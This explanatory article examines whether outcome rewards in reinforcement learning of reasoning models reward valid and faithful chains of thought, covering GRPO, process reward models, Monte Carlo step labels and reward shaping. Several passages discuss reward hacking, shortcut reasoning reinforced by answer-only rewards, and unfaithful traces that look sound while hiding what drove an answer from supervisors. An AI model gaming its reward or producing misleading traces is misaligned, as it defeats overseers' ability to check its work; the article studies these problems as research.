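# Do rewards for chain-of-thought reasoning reward correct reasoning or only correct answers?

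## Answers, reasoning and what a reward can see

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token depends on all the text before it, including the model's own output. Many current models use this to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Given a maths problem, such a model writes out calculations, false starts and corrections, sometimes for many pages, before it states an answer. The text between the question and the final answer is called the *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought.

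Companies train models to do this with reinforcement learning. The model makes attempts, a procedure scores them, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the method is central to systems such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 partly because computers can automatically check the results of many reasoning tasks. This check covers only the result, so the score is the same whether the trace contains a sound argument, a mistake that happened to lead to the right answer, or text that played no part in producing the answer. Whether such rewards still favour good reasoning, and whether rewards that score the steps do better, depends on exactly what affects each score.

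### From a score to a changed model

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes in detail how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early version of its R1 model. DeepSeek prompted the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. For each question the model wrote 16 responses, which differed because it drew each token at random from a probability distribution. A program then scored each response by comparing the final answer with a reference answer for maths problems, or by running the code against test cases for programming problems. Responses also received a format score, weighted equally, for keeping the reasoning inside its markers. Neither score depended on the quality of the reasoning. DeepSeek decided against using a second neural network to score the answers or the steps because it had observed that such scorers are prone to *reward hacking*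 in large-scale training, meaning that the model earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Over 10,400 training rounds of 32 questions each, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The model learns from the scores through GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO compares each response's score with the average for a group of responses to the same question. It makes above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely. The strength of each change depends on the response's *advantage*, which is its score minus the group's average, scaled by the spread of the group's scores.

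When a reward depends only on the final answer, every token in a response receives the same advantage, so the decisive step in a solution gets as much credit as an irrelevant remark. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) conclude in *VeriGate* that such training can reinforce shortcuts that keep answers correct without improving the reasoning. They also note that when all responses to a question earn the same score, none is above the average, and the model learns nothing from the reward. Before training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters received zero reward on every attempt for 45.6% of the problems in MATH, a standard collection of competition questions.

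An *outcome reward* is a training score that depends only on the final answer. When a program can check that answer, the training is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the usual form of the reward, which is 1 if the extracted answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not. *What Broke & Why* (2026) contrasts program checks with learned models that approximate the judgment. The word "verifiable" can mislead because ordinary RLVR checks only the answer and leaves the reasoning trace unverified.

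A *process reward* depends on the intermediate steps. Few tasks come with a program that can check a step written in ordinary prose, so process rewards usually come from a *process reward model* (PRM), a separate model trained to score each step. One version of GRPO uses process rewards. It measures each step's score against the group's average, and a token's advantage is the sum of these relative scores for all steps that end at or after that token. Different parts of one response can therefore have different advantages. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) also describes rewards for individual tokens. Granularity determines only where the scores apply, and researchers have several ideas of what a step's score should measure, which can disagree about the same step.

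AI safety researchers developed the distinction between supervising processes and supervising outcomes in informal discussion and in a 2022 post, *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. In it, Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organisation Ought argued that AI systems optimised for outcome measures will eventually game them. They credited any new ideas in the post mainly to Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato. In the same year, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues published *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, which reported what they believed to be the first experimental comparison of the two methods, on school maths problems. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) compared them on harder problems and warned that outcome supervision "may reward an unaligned process".

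### Right answers, valid traces, faithful traces

Answer correctness is the easiest property to define, because it means only that the answer matches the reference. The reasoning trace has two other properties, which discussions of "good reasoning" often treat as one.

*Validity* means that the written steps correctly derive the answer. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) require each step to follow the rules of its domain and to be consistent with the other steps and the conclusion. Someone who knows the domain can judge this from the written steps alone, and a program can do it for arithmetic or formal proofs.

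*Faithfulness* is whether the written steps reflect the computation that produced the answer. That computation happens in the numerical activations of a neural network, and Uesato and colleagues warned early on that a written trace does not necessarily represent it. A trace can be part of the computation, because a model does only a limited amount of work per token and writing down an intermediate result lets later tokens build on it. But the model doesn't have to use what it has written. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this difference in terms of paths. In faithful reasoning, the question influences the answer through the trace, while unfaithful reasoning also has a path from question to answer that bypasses the trace.

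Nwadike and colleagues propose a simple test for faithfulness, which is to change a step that should matter and check whether the answer changes as it should. If it doesn't, the trace is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer. Another common test plants a hint in the prompt and checks whether the model follows it without mentioning it in the trace. The two tests may disagree. Nwadike and colleagues report an objection from Zaman and Srivastava that many faithfulness tests require completeness, meaning that the trace must mention every influence on the answer. A trace might help produce an answer and still omit some of those influences.

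A reasoning trace can be valid or faithful without being both. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for judging individual traces, counts a trace with errors as faithful if the model actually made those errors in reaching its answer. It counts a trace with no factual errors as unfaithful if the model produced it afterwards to justify an answer it already had. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) similarly distinguishes traces that function as part of the computation from those that mainly rationalise the answer after the fact.

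### One fraction, four traces

In his foreword to Ekhad's *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (2017), the mathematician Doron Zeilberger describes how Haim Shapira, teaching probability to engineering students, arrived at the answer 16/64. Shapira "simplified" it by crossing out both 6s, which left 1/4, the correct value. No student objected for over a minute.

Suppose a language model gets the same task, to simplify 16/64, and writes four responses.

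Trace A divides the top and bottom by 16 and gets 1/4. The model would not have reached 1/4 without that step.

Trace B crosses out the two 6s and gets 1/4. The model relies on this step too, so the trace is faithful, but the step is invalid.

Trace C contains the same words as trace A, but the model's internal computation had fixed the answer at 1/4 before the first word of the trace, and the derivation did not affect the answer.

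Trace D divides top and bottom by 8, correctly reaches 2/8, and then slips and writes 1/3. The model relies on both steps.

| Trace | Answer | Outcome reward | Perfect step checker | Test of whether the model used the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: divides by 16 | 1/4 | 1 | passes every step | used |
| B: cancels the 6s | 1/4 | 1 | rejects the cancellation | used |
| C: same text as A, answer already fixed | 1/4 | 1 | passes every step | not used |
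| D: reaches 2/8, then writes 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | passes the first step, rejects the last | used |

The *semantics of a reward* is the pattern in such a table of which differences between traces change the score and which do not. (Pan and colleagues use the similar phrase "reward semantics" as one of the headings under which they classify learned reward models.) Replacing trace A with trace B leaves an outcome reward at 1 but changes the step checker's verdict. Replacing trace A with trace C changes neither.

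A better step checker could not distinguish trace C from trace A, because their text is identical and any scorer that reads only the text must give them the same score. Telling them apart requires access to the model that wrote them. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut the trace off after each successive token, make the model answer, and measure how far the probability of its final answer differs from the probability with the full trace. The average difference is the trace's *causal importance* (CIR). CIR is high for trace A, where the answer 1/4 becomes likely only after the division appears, and near zero for trace C, where the answer is as likely at the start as at the end.

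Yu and colleagues pair this with a measure of *sufficiency* (SR). They delete the stated answer from the trace and ask a second model to infer it, once with the question and once without. If the two answers agree, the trace was enough on its own. Sufficiency depends on what a reader can recover from the text, so it is the same for traces A and C. It is a weaker requirement than validity, because a trace can point clearly to an answer and still skip steps or include an invalid step.

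Language models do produce traces like B and C. Uesato and colleagues show a trace like B, picked as a bad case, from a model trained on final answers. The problem was to find how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice on each outing. The model correctly found that he uses six masks a day, then wrote the nonsensical statement that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and reached the right answer, 12.

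The evidence for trace C is less direct, because nobody can observe when a model settles on its answer. Yu and colleagues found puzzle tasks on which cutting the trace short left the answer's probability essentially unchanged, and they infer that the model had in effect decided before it began to reason. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Boppana and colleagues on models that keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. It also cites two studies in which traces tended to be faithful when the model needed them to perform well. If that holds generally, trace C should be most common on easy questions such as 16/64.

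### What a reader needs from a trace

People read traces for different reasons, so they need different properties from them. Someone checking an answer needs a valid trace. A correct derivation shows that 16/64 equals 1/4 whether or not the model used it, so trace C serves this reader as well as trace A does. A student has much the same need, since trace C teaches the method properly while trace B teaches something false. Uesato and colleagues single out the classroom case because wrong traces are easy to filter out when the answer is also wrong, but hard to catch when the answer is right.

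By contrast, a supervisor who reads traces to check whether a model is cheating on a task, or acting on a consideration it should ignore, needs to know what actually drove the output. Trace C is the worst of the four for this purpose because it looks impeccable but carries no information about the cause of the answer, while the blunder in trace B at least shows what the model did. Debugging also depends on knowing the cause, since correcting a mistake in a trace the model never used doesn't fix whatever produced the answer.

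When the reward depends only on the answer, none of this affects the GRPO update. If the four traces make up the whole group, their average reward is 0.75, so traces A, B and C are each 0.25 above the average and trace D is 0.75 below it. The update therefore reinforces the illegal cancellation in trace B with the same advantage as the legal division in trace A, and it makes every step in trace D less likely, including the correct step from 16/64 to 2/8.

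That is the result of one update on one question, and 16/64 is one of the few fractions where cancelling digits works. Leaving aside fractions that end in zeros, the trick works for only four fractions below 1 with a two-digit numerator and denominator: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. For 13/39, it gives 1/9 instead of 1/3, so the outcome reward is 0. Over a large and varied set of fractions, a model that cancels digits would lose reward far more often than it gained, so training on answers alone would suppress the habit without anyone scoring the steps. Neither the outcome reward nor the perfect step checker would suppress the approach in Trace C, because a model that fixes the right answer first and then writes a valid derivation gets full marks from both on every fraction.

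## Theory: when rewarding answers favours valid reasoning

Rewarding correct answers suppresses digit-cancelling because it usually gives wrong answers. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) turn this intuition into a theorem about GRPO in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Their theorem is the strongest theoretical argument that outcome rewards are enough to encourage valid reasoning. They count a trace as valid if its logic is accurate and complete, whether or not the model used that logic to reach its answer.

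### The theorem

For a single question, let p be the share of the model's traces that are valid, α (alpha) the chance that a valid trace ends in the right answer, and β (beta) the chance that an invalid trace does.

Wen and colleagues assume that α is greater than β, because pretraining on a vast amount of text has given the model a strong tendency to draw the conclusions that its arguments support. They also assume that the group of responses is large enough to give a stable average and contains both right and wrong answers.

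Since a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a valid trace earns α on average and an invalid trace earns β. The mean reward is

μ = pα + (1 − p)β.

With σ as the standard deviation of the rewards, the expected advantage of a valid trace is (α − μ)/σ. Substituting the expression for μ gives

valid traces: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

invalid traces: −p(α − β)/σ.

If α is greater than β, valid traces have a positive expected advantage and invalid traces a negative one. This is true for any p between 0 and 1, so the update favours valid reasoning even in a model that seldom produces it.

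Suppose that 30% of traces are valid, that valid traces reach the right answer 90% of the time, and that invalid traces do so 40% of the time. The mean reward is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55. Because the reward is always 0 or 1, σ is the square root of 0.55 × 0.45, or about 0.50. The expected advantage comes to about +0.70 for valid traces and −0.30 for invalid ones. Those averages combine four kinds of response:

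| Trace | Answer | Share of responses | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | right | 27% | +0.90 |
| Valid | wrong | 3% | −1.11 |
| Invalid | right | 28% | +0.90 |
| Invalid | wrong | 42% | −1.11 |

An invalid trace with a right answer gets +0.90, the same as a valid one, and invalid traces make up 51% of the traces with right answers. Invalid traces do badly on average only because most of them end in wrong answers. The theorem is therefore compatible with an update that gives about half of its positive reinforcement to invalid reasoning.

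Wen and colleagues also describe an ideal case in which α is close to 1 and β is close to 0. Right answers then come almost entirely from valid traces, and the outcome reward works as well as checking the whole trace. They doubt that real models start in this state, and think even DeepSeek-V3, the large model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, fell short of it.

### When shortcuts win

The signs of the expected advantages depend only on α − β. Suppose a shortcut gives the right answer 80% of the time, while the model's careful derivations are long and error-prone and succeed only 60% of the time. (A valid derivation can still lead to a wrong answer if the model miscopies the result.) With 30% of traces valid, as before, the mean reward is 0.74. The expected advantage is now about −0.32 for a valid trace and +0.14 for an invalid one, so GRPO makes careful derivations less likely.

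Wen and colleagues concede that this assumption can fail, because a base model may have picked up biases that are wrong but happen to produce right answers. Training could then reinforce those biases. They suggest human feedback, or learning from another model's reasoning, as remedies. The theorem applies to each question separately, so the assumption can hold on one question and fail on another. When simplifying 16/64, for example, cancelling the 6s always gives the right answer, 1/4, so β is 1 for that shortcut and α cannot exceed it.

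*Rate or Fate?* (Rad et al., 2026) reaches the same condition from a different problem, in which a checker sometimes accepts wrong answers and sometimes rejects right ones. Training improves the model if the checker accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, makes it worse if the checker accepts them at a lower rate, and leaves it drifting if the two rates are equal. An outcome reward is a similarly noisy checker of traces, accepting valid ones at rate α and invalid ones at rate β.

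Under their equation, applied to traces, the share of valid ones, p, changes at a rate proportional to (α − β)p²(1 − p)²/σ. With α at 0.9 and β at 0.4, a model whose traces are 3% valid improves about fifty times more slowly than one whose traces are 30% valid. The share rises in both cases, but a training run has a limited number of updates, so the slower model may not improve much before training ends.

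*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tests the prediction about direction with real checkers that accept some wrong answers. In three model families, training did not make those wrong answers more common, and in one family they became slightly rarer. This supports the algebra when the error is in checking answers. It is weaker evidence about invalid traces, because a right answer reached by bad reasoning passes even a flawless checker.

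Multiple-choice questions raise β directly, because a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) argues that on these tasks GRPO reinforces the correct letter whether the model reasoned or guessed. GRPO's scaling makes this worse on hard questions. If eight of 16 responses are right, each right answer has an advantage of +1. If only one is right, its advantage is about +3.9, and on a question the model can hardly solve, that answer is quite likely to be a guess.

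The paper illustrates the damage with two maths problems on which a small GRPO-trained model derived the correct result and then chose the wrong answer letter. With only two examples, both picked because a rival training method got them right, we can't tell how common this failure is. It is different in kind from the failure in trace B, because here the reasoning is valid but the answer doesn't follow from it.

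### β can rise during training

The theorem treats α and β as fixed at the moment of an update. Wen and colleagues expect training to push α up and β down, which would widen the gap between them and speed up progress. They don't prove this, and the same update rule gives a reason to expect β to rise.

Suppose each update multiplies the probability of each of the four kinds of response in the table by a factor that depends on its advantage. All right answers have the same advantage, so they grow by the same factor, and the split between valid and invalid traces among them stays at 49 to 51. Valid traces increase from 30% of all responses to 49%, as the theorem predicts. They stop there because once every answer is right, every advantage in GRPO is zero. By then β has risen from 0.4 to 1, because the only invalid traces left are those that reach right answers.

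In real training, unlike in this model, the same parameters produce the answers to every question, so reinforcing a shortcut on one question makes it more likely on others, where it may fail and lose reward. How far β rises therefore depends on how widely the shortcut works. In the training run that accompanies the theorem, a larger share of the right answers came to have valid traces, as judged by another language model.

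A result on logic problems looks much more like the simple model. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) reports training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using a reward for the final answer and its format. On the hard part of ProverQA, a set of logic questions, correct answers rose from 46.0% to 91.31%, but sound reasoning, as judged by a GPT model, rose only from 9.0% to 21.97%.

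These figures put limits on β. Before training, 91% of traces were unsound and only 46% of answers were right, so at most 51% of unsound traces ended in a right answer. After training, at least 89% of unsound traces must have ended in a right answer, even if every sound trace did too. Valid reasoning became more common, in line with the theorem, while the gap that drives further improvement nearly closed. The exact percentages depend on the GPT judge, but the judge would have to be badly wrong to reverse the conclusion.

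### Does the argument extend to faithfulness?

The theorem as stated does not cover faithfulness, because trace C counts as valid even though the model never used that derivation.

The algebra, however, works for any property that divides responses into two kinds. Wen and colleagues replace "valid" and "invalid" with "long" and "short" to explain why R1-Zero's responses grew longer during training. If long traces reach the right answer more often, GRPO reinforces length. One can do the same for faithfulness, with α as the chance of a right answer when the model relies on its trace and β as the chance when it doesn't. If the model can simplify a fraction without writing anything down, α and β are about equal, and an outcome reward favours neither kind of response. If a problem is too long to solve internally, α is much larger than β, and the reward favours responses in which the model relies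 on its trace.

In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) analyse a very small transformer, with a single layer, on a task of following links through a graph. The model cannot solve this task without writing intermediate steps. They prove that when training rewards only the final answer, the model still converges on an algorithm that moves through the graph one point at a time. Its written steps are both correct and necessary to the answer.

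The proof requires enough easy examples in the training data, meaning questions with short paths. The model then learns a method that also works on longer paths than it has practised. As the share of easy examples goes to zero, learning becomes infeasible. The result gives a clear case in which answer rewards produce faithful reasoning, but it depends on the task ruling out correct answers reached without such reasoning. A large language model can often answer an ordinary question correctly either way.

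### How much data an outcome reward needs

A reward that favours valid reasoning can still train a model very slowly. In the worked example, knowing whether an answer is right gives about 0.17 bits of information about whether its trace is valid, while a perfect step checker would give 0.88 bits.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses information theory to defend outcome rewards. It considers a model that examines some reasoning, writes down its thoughts and predicts whether the outcome is right. If the input alone does not reveal the outcome, and the outcome depends closely on which steps are correct, then accurate predictions require thoughts that contain information about the steps. The guarantee weakens if either condition fails. The second condition is another way of requiring a large gap between α and β. The result also concerns how well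 a model tracks the validity of the reasoning it judges, not whether its own reasoning is valid.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) makes the best-known argument that learning suffers little without a reward for each step. It studies offline learning, in which the learner has a fixed set of recorded attempts and cannot make new ones. Each attempt has H steps. Process supervision records a reward for every step, while outcome supervision records only the total of those rewards.

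Jia and colleagues' method estimates the missing step rewards by finding a scoring function whose sums over steps best match the recorded totals. It uses this function to score each step, then runs any algorithm designed for process rewards. The function could overrate one step and underrate another by the same amount, leaving the total correct. Jia and colleagues show that such errors will show up in other totals if many attempts pass through the same intermediate states, because an early error that cancels against one ending will not cancel against all the other endings that follow the same state. The amount of data needed for a given accuracy then grows as a power of the number of steps, H. They conclude that any advantage of process supervision in practice probably comes from weaknesses in current algorithms.

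The theorem needs *coverage*, meaning that the recorded attempts must include, often enough, the states and actions that the desired policy would use. Suppose an attempt consists of 20 choices between two options, the recorded attempts chose at random, and the desired policy always picks the first option. If the state doesn't depend on earlier choices, the desired policy picks the first option in each state only twice as often as the recorded attempts do. If the state includes the full history, the desired path appears in only about one attempt in a million. A language model is in the second situation, because its state is all the text so far. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this in discussing DPO, which trains language models on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They write that coverage of states in that setting essentially reduces to coverage of whole trajectories, which can be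 exponentially more demanding.

They also assume that the outcome equals the sum of the step rewards. Trace B breaks this assumption if step rewards measure validity, because its only step is invalid and should score 0, yet the outcome is 1. Their equivalence result is about how much data it takes to find a policy with a high total reward. If that total measures only whether the answer is correct, the result does not guarantee that the steps are valid.

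### Why later results find a gap

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, keep the offline setting and vary how step rewards combine into an outcome. When the outcome is a sum and only the total is observed, they find that the number of attempts required grows as H⁴, compared with a known lower bound of H³ for process supervision. The extra factor of H is modest and agrees with the earlier theorem.

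However, when the outcome is 1 only if every step succeeds, any learner may need on the order of 2^H attempts, where H is the number of steps, even though the data cover each individual action well. For example, a random setting of a lock with 20 two-way switches opens it about once in a million tries, and a failed try gives almost no information about which switches were wrong. If each switch signalled whether it was in the right position, one try would be enough to identify the correct setting.

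A derivation resembles the lock, since one bad step makes it invalid. If right answers come only from valid derivations, then α is 1 and β is 0, which is the ideal case for Wen and colleagues. The two results are compatible because the theorem that GRPO's update favours valid reasoning assumes that each group contains both right and wrong answers. With 16 responses per group and a one-in-a-million chance that each succeeds, nearly every group contains only failures, and the model learns nothing from it.

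Pretrained models avoid the worst of this problem because their steps are much more accurate than coin flips. At 90% accuracy per step, all 20 steps succeed about 12% of the time, so a group of 16 attempts contains about two successes on average. Easy questions also make success more likely. In the proof by Ran-Milo and colleagues, short paths play this role by supplying rewards before the model can complete long ones.

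RLVR is also online rather than offline, since the model generates new attempts as it trains. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study that setting and again find near-equivalence, to within roughly a factor of H, when some distribution of states and actions covers everything the candidate policies might do. But they also construct a two-step problem in which the gap is exponential. The reward at each step has a simple mathematical form with d parameters. A learner that sees each reward separately can use that form to learn in about d² episodes, while one that sees only their sum needs a number exponential in d. Learning can therefore be hard even when the reasoning is short, because summing the rewards can hide the structure that makes each one easy to learn.

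In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) finds a much smaller gap for a different task, learning to judge whether a chain of reasoning reaches the right answer. For chains of n steps, learning from outcome labels takes about n/ln n times as many examples as learning from step labels, or 6.7 times as many for 20 steps. The gap exists only if two models can give the same answers while reasoning differently, as language models ordinarily can. On competition maths problems averaging 14.3 steps, Guo measured a ratio of 4.8, compared with a predicted 5.4. Guo notes that the gap is consistent with the theorem of Jia and colleagues, which allows any gap that grows no faster than a power of the number of steps. Guo also acknowledges that the formulas behind the ratio give no useful estimate of how many examples a model with 8 billion parameters would need.

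In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) argues that the difficulty of detecting a mistake from final answers depends on where in the trace it occurs. Later steps blur the effect of an early one, because they may repair a mistake or spoil a sound start. Emadi assumes that each step preserves at most a fixed fraction η (eta) of the statistical difference between a good and a bad earlier step. The number of outcomes needed to tell the two apart then grows exponentially with the distance from the step to the answer. With η at 0.9 and a moderate initial difference, the lower bound is about 23 outcomes for a step ten steps from the end, 1,600 at fifty steps and 300,000 at a hundred. Sampling more continuations from the same point helps less than one might expect, because their results are correlated. Emadi says the theorem of Jia and colleagues does not cover this setting, because coverage worsens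 exponentially with the number of steps.

The values of η in these calculations are illustrative. If a model's early choices firmly decide the outcome, η would be close to 1 and there would be little decay. Any decay shrinks the gap between α and β for traces that differ only in an early step. An invalid opening that the model usually recovers from reduces its reward very little, so training on an outcome reward will be slow to remove it.

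## Theory: what a score on a single step measures

Scoring each step could penalise an invalid opening even when the model usually recovers from it, but whether it does depends on what the score measures. Researchers use "process reward" for at least four quantities: whether a step is correct, how likely the model is to reach the right answer after it, how much the step changed that likelihood, and how much more probable training has made the step. Only the first requires examining the step itself, since the others can be derived from checking final answers.

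### Four kinds of step score

A *correctness* score is 1 if the step is true and follows from what came before, and 0 otherwise. The labels come from people, from another language model, or from programs that check the steps when they are formal enough. Human annotators labelled the steps in OpenAI's PRM800K dataset. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, used a 72-billion-parameter model to judge every step in 860,000 responses. They argue that a process reward model should judge only the current step, so its score should not depend on later steps.

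A *success-probability* score is the chance that a model reaches the right answer if it continues from this step. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, use it to label steps without human annotators, and define a step's quality as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". They cut a solution off after the step, let a language model complete it N times, and compare the final answers with the reference. This gives two possible labels:

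soft label = (continuations that reach the right answer) / N

hard label = 1 if any continuation reaches the right answer, otherwise 0.

If two continuations out of eight succeed, the soft label is 0.25 and the hard label is 1. Researchers call these *Monte Carlo labels* because Monte Carlo estimation means estimating a quantity by random sampling.

A *progress* score is the change in success probability. If qₜ is the chance of success after step t, and q₀ is the chance before the model has written anything, then

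progress of step t = qₜ − qₜ₋₁.

Reinforcement learning researchers call the change in success probability from before a step to after it the step's advantage. GRPO's advantage instead compares whole responses with each other. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, prefer the step's advantage to success probability alone, which also depends on how strong the position was before the step. A search that keeps only the partial solutions with the highest success probability may keep a step that lowered the chance by 0.05 from a strong position and discard one that raised it by 0.20 from a weak position. The labels again come from sampled continuations, taken from points before and after the step.

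An *implicit* reward compares the probabilities that two language models give to the same step. One is a trained model and the other is a reference model, typically a copy from before that training:

implicit reward = λ log(probability under trained model / probability under reference model),

where λ (lambda) sets the scale. The steps need no labels of their own. A trace's probability is the product of its steps' probabilities, so the step rewards add up to the same log ratio for the whole trace, and training can fit that total to the outcome. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, describe a PRM of this kind by Yuan and colleagues, trained only on whether answers are right. They object that it leaves the connection between a particular step and the outcome unclear.

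One can work out that connection in an ideal case, where a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and training finds the best trade-off between earning reward and staying close to the reference model. Jia and colleagues show that the trained model's probability for each trace is then proportional to the reference probability times e^(reward/λ). Every trace with a right answer therefore has the same total implicit reward, whether or not the trace is valid. Adding up the probabilities of all continuations gives the reward for a single step. When λ is 1, this reward is the change in log(1 + 1.72q) over the step, where q is the reference model's success probability. The ideal implicit reward is therefore a rescaled version of progress.

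### How the scores differ on 16/64

Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 correctly 70% of the time before it has written any steps. The table gives illustrative scores for steps from traces A, B and D when this model generates the continuations and is also the reference model.

| Step | Correctness | Success probability | Progress | Ideal implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: divides by 16, gets 1/4 | 1 | 0.99 | +0.29 | +0.20 |
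| B: cancels the 6s, gets 1/4 | 0 | 0.98 | +0.28 | +0.20 |
| D, step 1: divides by 8, gets 2/8 | 1 | 0.85 | +0.15 | +0.11 |
| D, step 2: turns 2/8 into 1/3 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.80 | −0.82 |

After the model cancels the 6s, nearly every continuation ends in 1/4, because the trace already contains the right answer. The invalid step therefore scores close to 1 on success probability but 0 on correctness. It does about as well as dividing by 16 on all three answer-based measures, and better than the valid first step of trace D.

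None of the four scores measures faithfulness, and a PRM that reads only the text cannot distinguish trace C from trace A. Progress comes closest if the model that wrote the trace also writes the continuations. If that model always gets the right answer for 16/64, its success probability is 1 throughout, so every step's progress is 0. But this doesn't show that the model didn't use its trace, because each continuation gives it another chance to write out the reasoning it needs. The causal importance measure of Yu and colleagues avoids this problem by making the model answer as soon as the trace is cut off.

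### Errors in Monte Carlo labels

Developers often train PRMs on Monte Carlo labels and then treat the scores as judgments of whether each step is correct. This is a mistake for the step that cancels the 6s, however many continuations they sample, because the continuations reach the correct answer, 1/4, even though the step is invalid.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of labeling error. A wrong step scores high when the model later corrects the mistake. If the model in the example usually rechecked its work, the slip from 2/8 to 1/3 might score 0.6 instead of 0.05. A correct step scores low when the model makes a mistake afterwards, so a correct early step in a hard problem can look like a mistake. In both cases the label partly reflects the ability of the model that continues the solution, which does not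 affect whether the step is valid.

A hard label marks a step correct if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, so a wrong step can be marked correct when the model only occasionally recovers from it. If the model recovers 10% of the time, a wrong step is marked correct in 34% of cases with four continuations and 57% with eight. However, more continuations also make a right step less likely to be marked wrong. If the model succeeds from a right step 30% of the time, the chance that every continuation fails drops from 24% with four to 6% with eight.

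Wang and colleagues checked by hand 160 steps from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations and became less accurate with more, probably because more wrong steps passed. Xie and colleagues found much lower accuracy on PRM800K, whose problems are harder. They generated continuations with seven models, and the hard labels matched human judgments between 61.0% and 66.5% of the time, depending on the model. Larger models were not always more accurate, since a general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters did slightly worse than a maths model with 1.5 billion. They then had another language model identify continuations that succeeded only by correcting the step, and counted those as failures. This raised accuracy to 71.0% at best, so unless that model missed many corrections, self-correction explains only part of the disagreement between hard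 labels and human judgments.

Zhang and colleagues compared Monte Carlo labels with their language-model judge on the same 860,000 responses. The two methods agreed on where the error was in only about 40% of them. PRMs trained on human or judge labels were better at finding the first wrong step in a solution than PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels. With Monte Carlo labels, PRMs performed best when a step counted as correct if even one of eight continuations succeeded, and worse under stricter thresholds. A likely reason is that a low success rate is ambiguous. Two successes out of eight could mean a valid step on a hard problem or a mistake that the model sometimes repairs.

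The difference also affects how to score a whole solution. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given the earlier ones, multiplying the scores gives the probability that the whole solution is correct. Success probabilities all estimate the chance of the same event, a right final answer, so multiplying them counts the same doubt several times. The last one already takes the whole solution into account. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, while products or minimums worked better for those trained on human or judge labels.

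### Rewards that cancel out

Over a whole trace, progress depends only on where the trace starts and ends. Suppose a model's success probability goes through 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 1 in a valid trace, and through 0.3, 0.8, 0.95 and 1 in a trace that opens with an invalid shortcut. The progress scores are:

valid trace: 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.7

shortcut: 0.5 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.7.

The shortcut scores higher than the valid opening, but the later steps exactly offset the difference because each intermediate probability is added once and subtracted once. The total is therefore the final probability minus the starting probability.

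This is an example of *potential-based shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, introduced as a safe way to give a learner extra guidance. A potential Φ (phi) assigns a number to every state the learner can be in. Moving from state s to state s′ earns an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ (gamma) is a discount on future rewards, equal to 1 in the example above. They proved that adding such rewards leaves the best strategy unchanged. Other kinds of added reward carry no such guarantee and may make a worse strategy optimal, unless one knows more about the task. Wiewiora (2003) later proved that a learner receiving these rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial estimates of future reward already include the potential. Shaping therefore works like a head start.

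Potential-based shaping cannot favour a valid reasoning trace over an invalid one if the potential has the same start and end values for both. If the potential is the probability of success, all traces with right answers end at 1. A different potential could separate valid from invalid traces by giving the valid ones a higher end value, but someone would then have to judge which traces are valid.

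*Linking Process to Outcome* uses vocabulary that can easily hide this. It defines a "wrong state" as one from which the trace can no longer reach the right answer, and h as the probability that a step enters such a state when the earlier steps did not. The potential is the logarithm of the probability that the trace has avoided wrong states so far, which makes the reward for each step log(1 − h). Training treats every trace with a right answer as free of wrong states, so it pushes the reward for cancelling the 6s towards 0, the highest possible value.

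The success probabilities themselves do not cancel this way. Their sum over all steps is 2.4 for the valid trace and 2.75 for the shortcut. A model could also collect more reward by adding steps that change nothing. In an extreme case, Setlur and colleagues found that training on success probabilities from a strong model produced a model that only rephrased the question.

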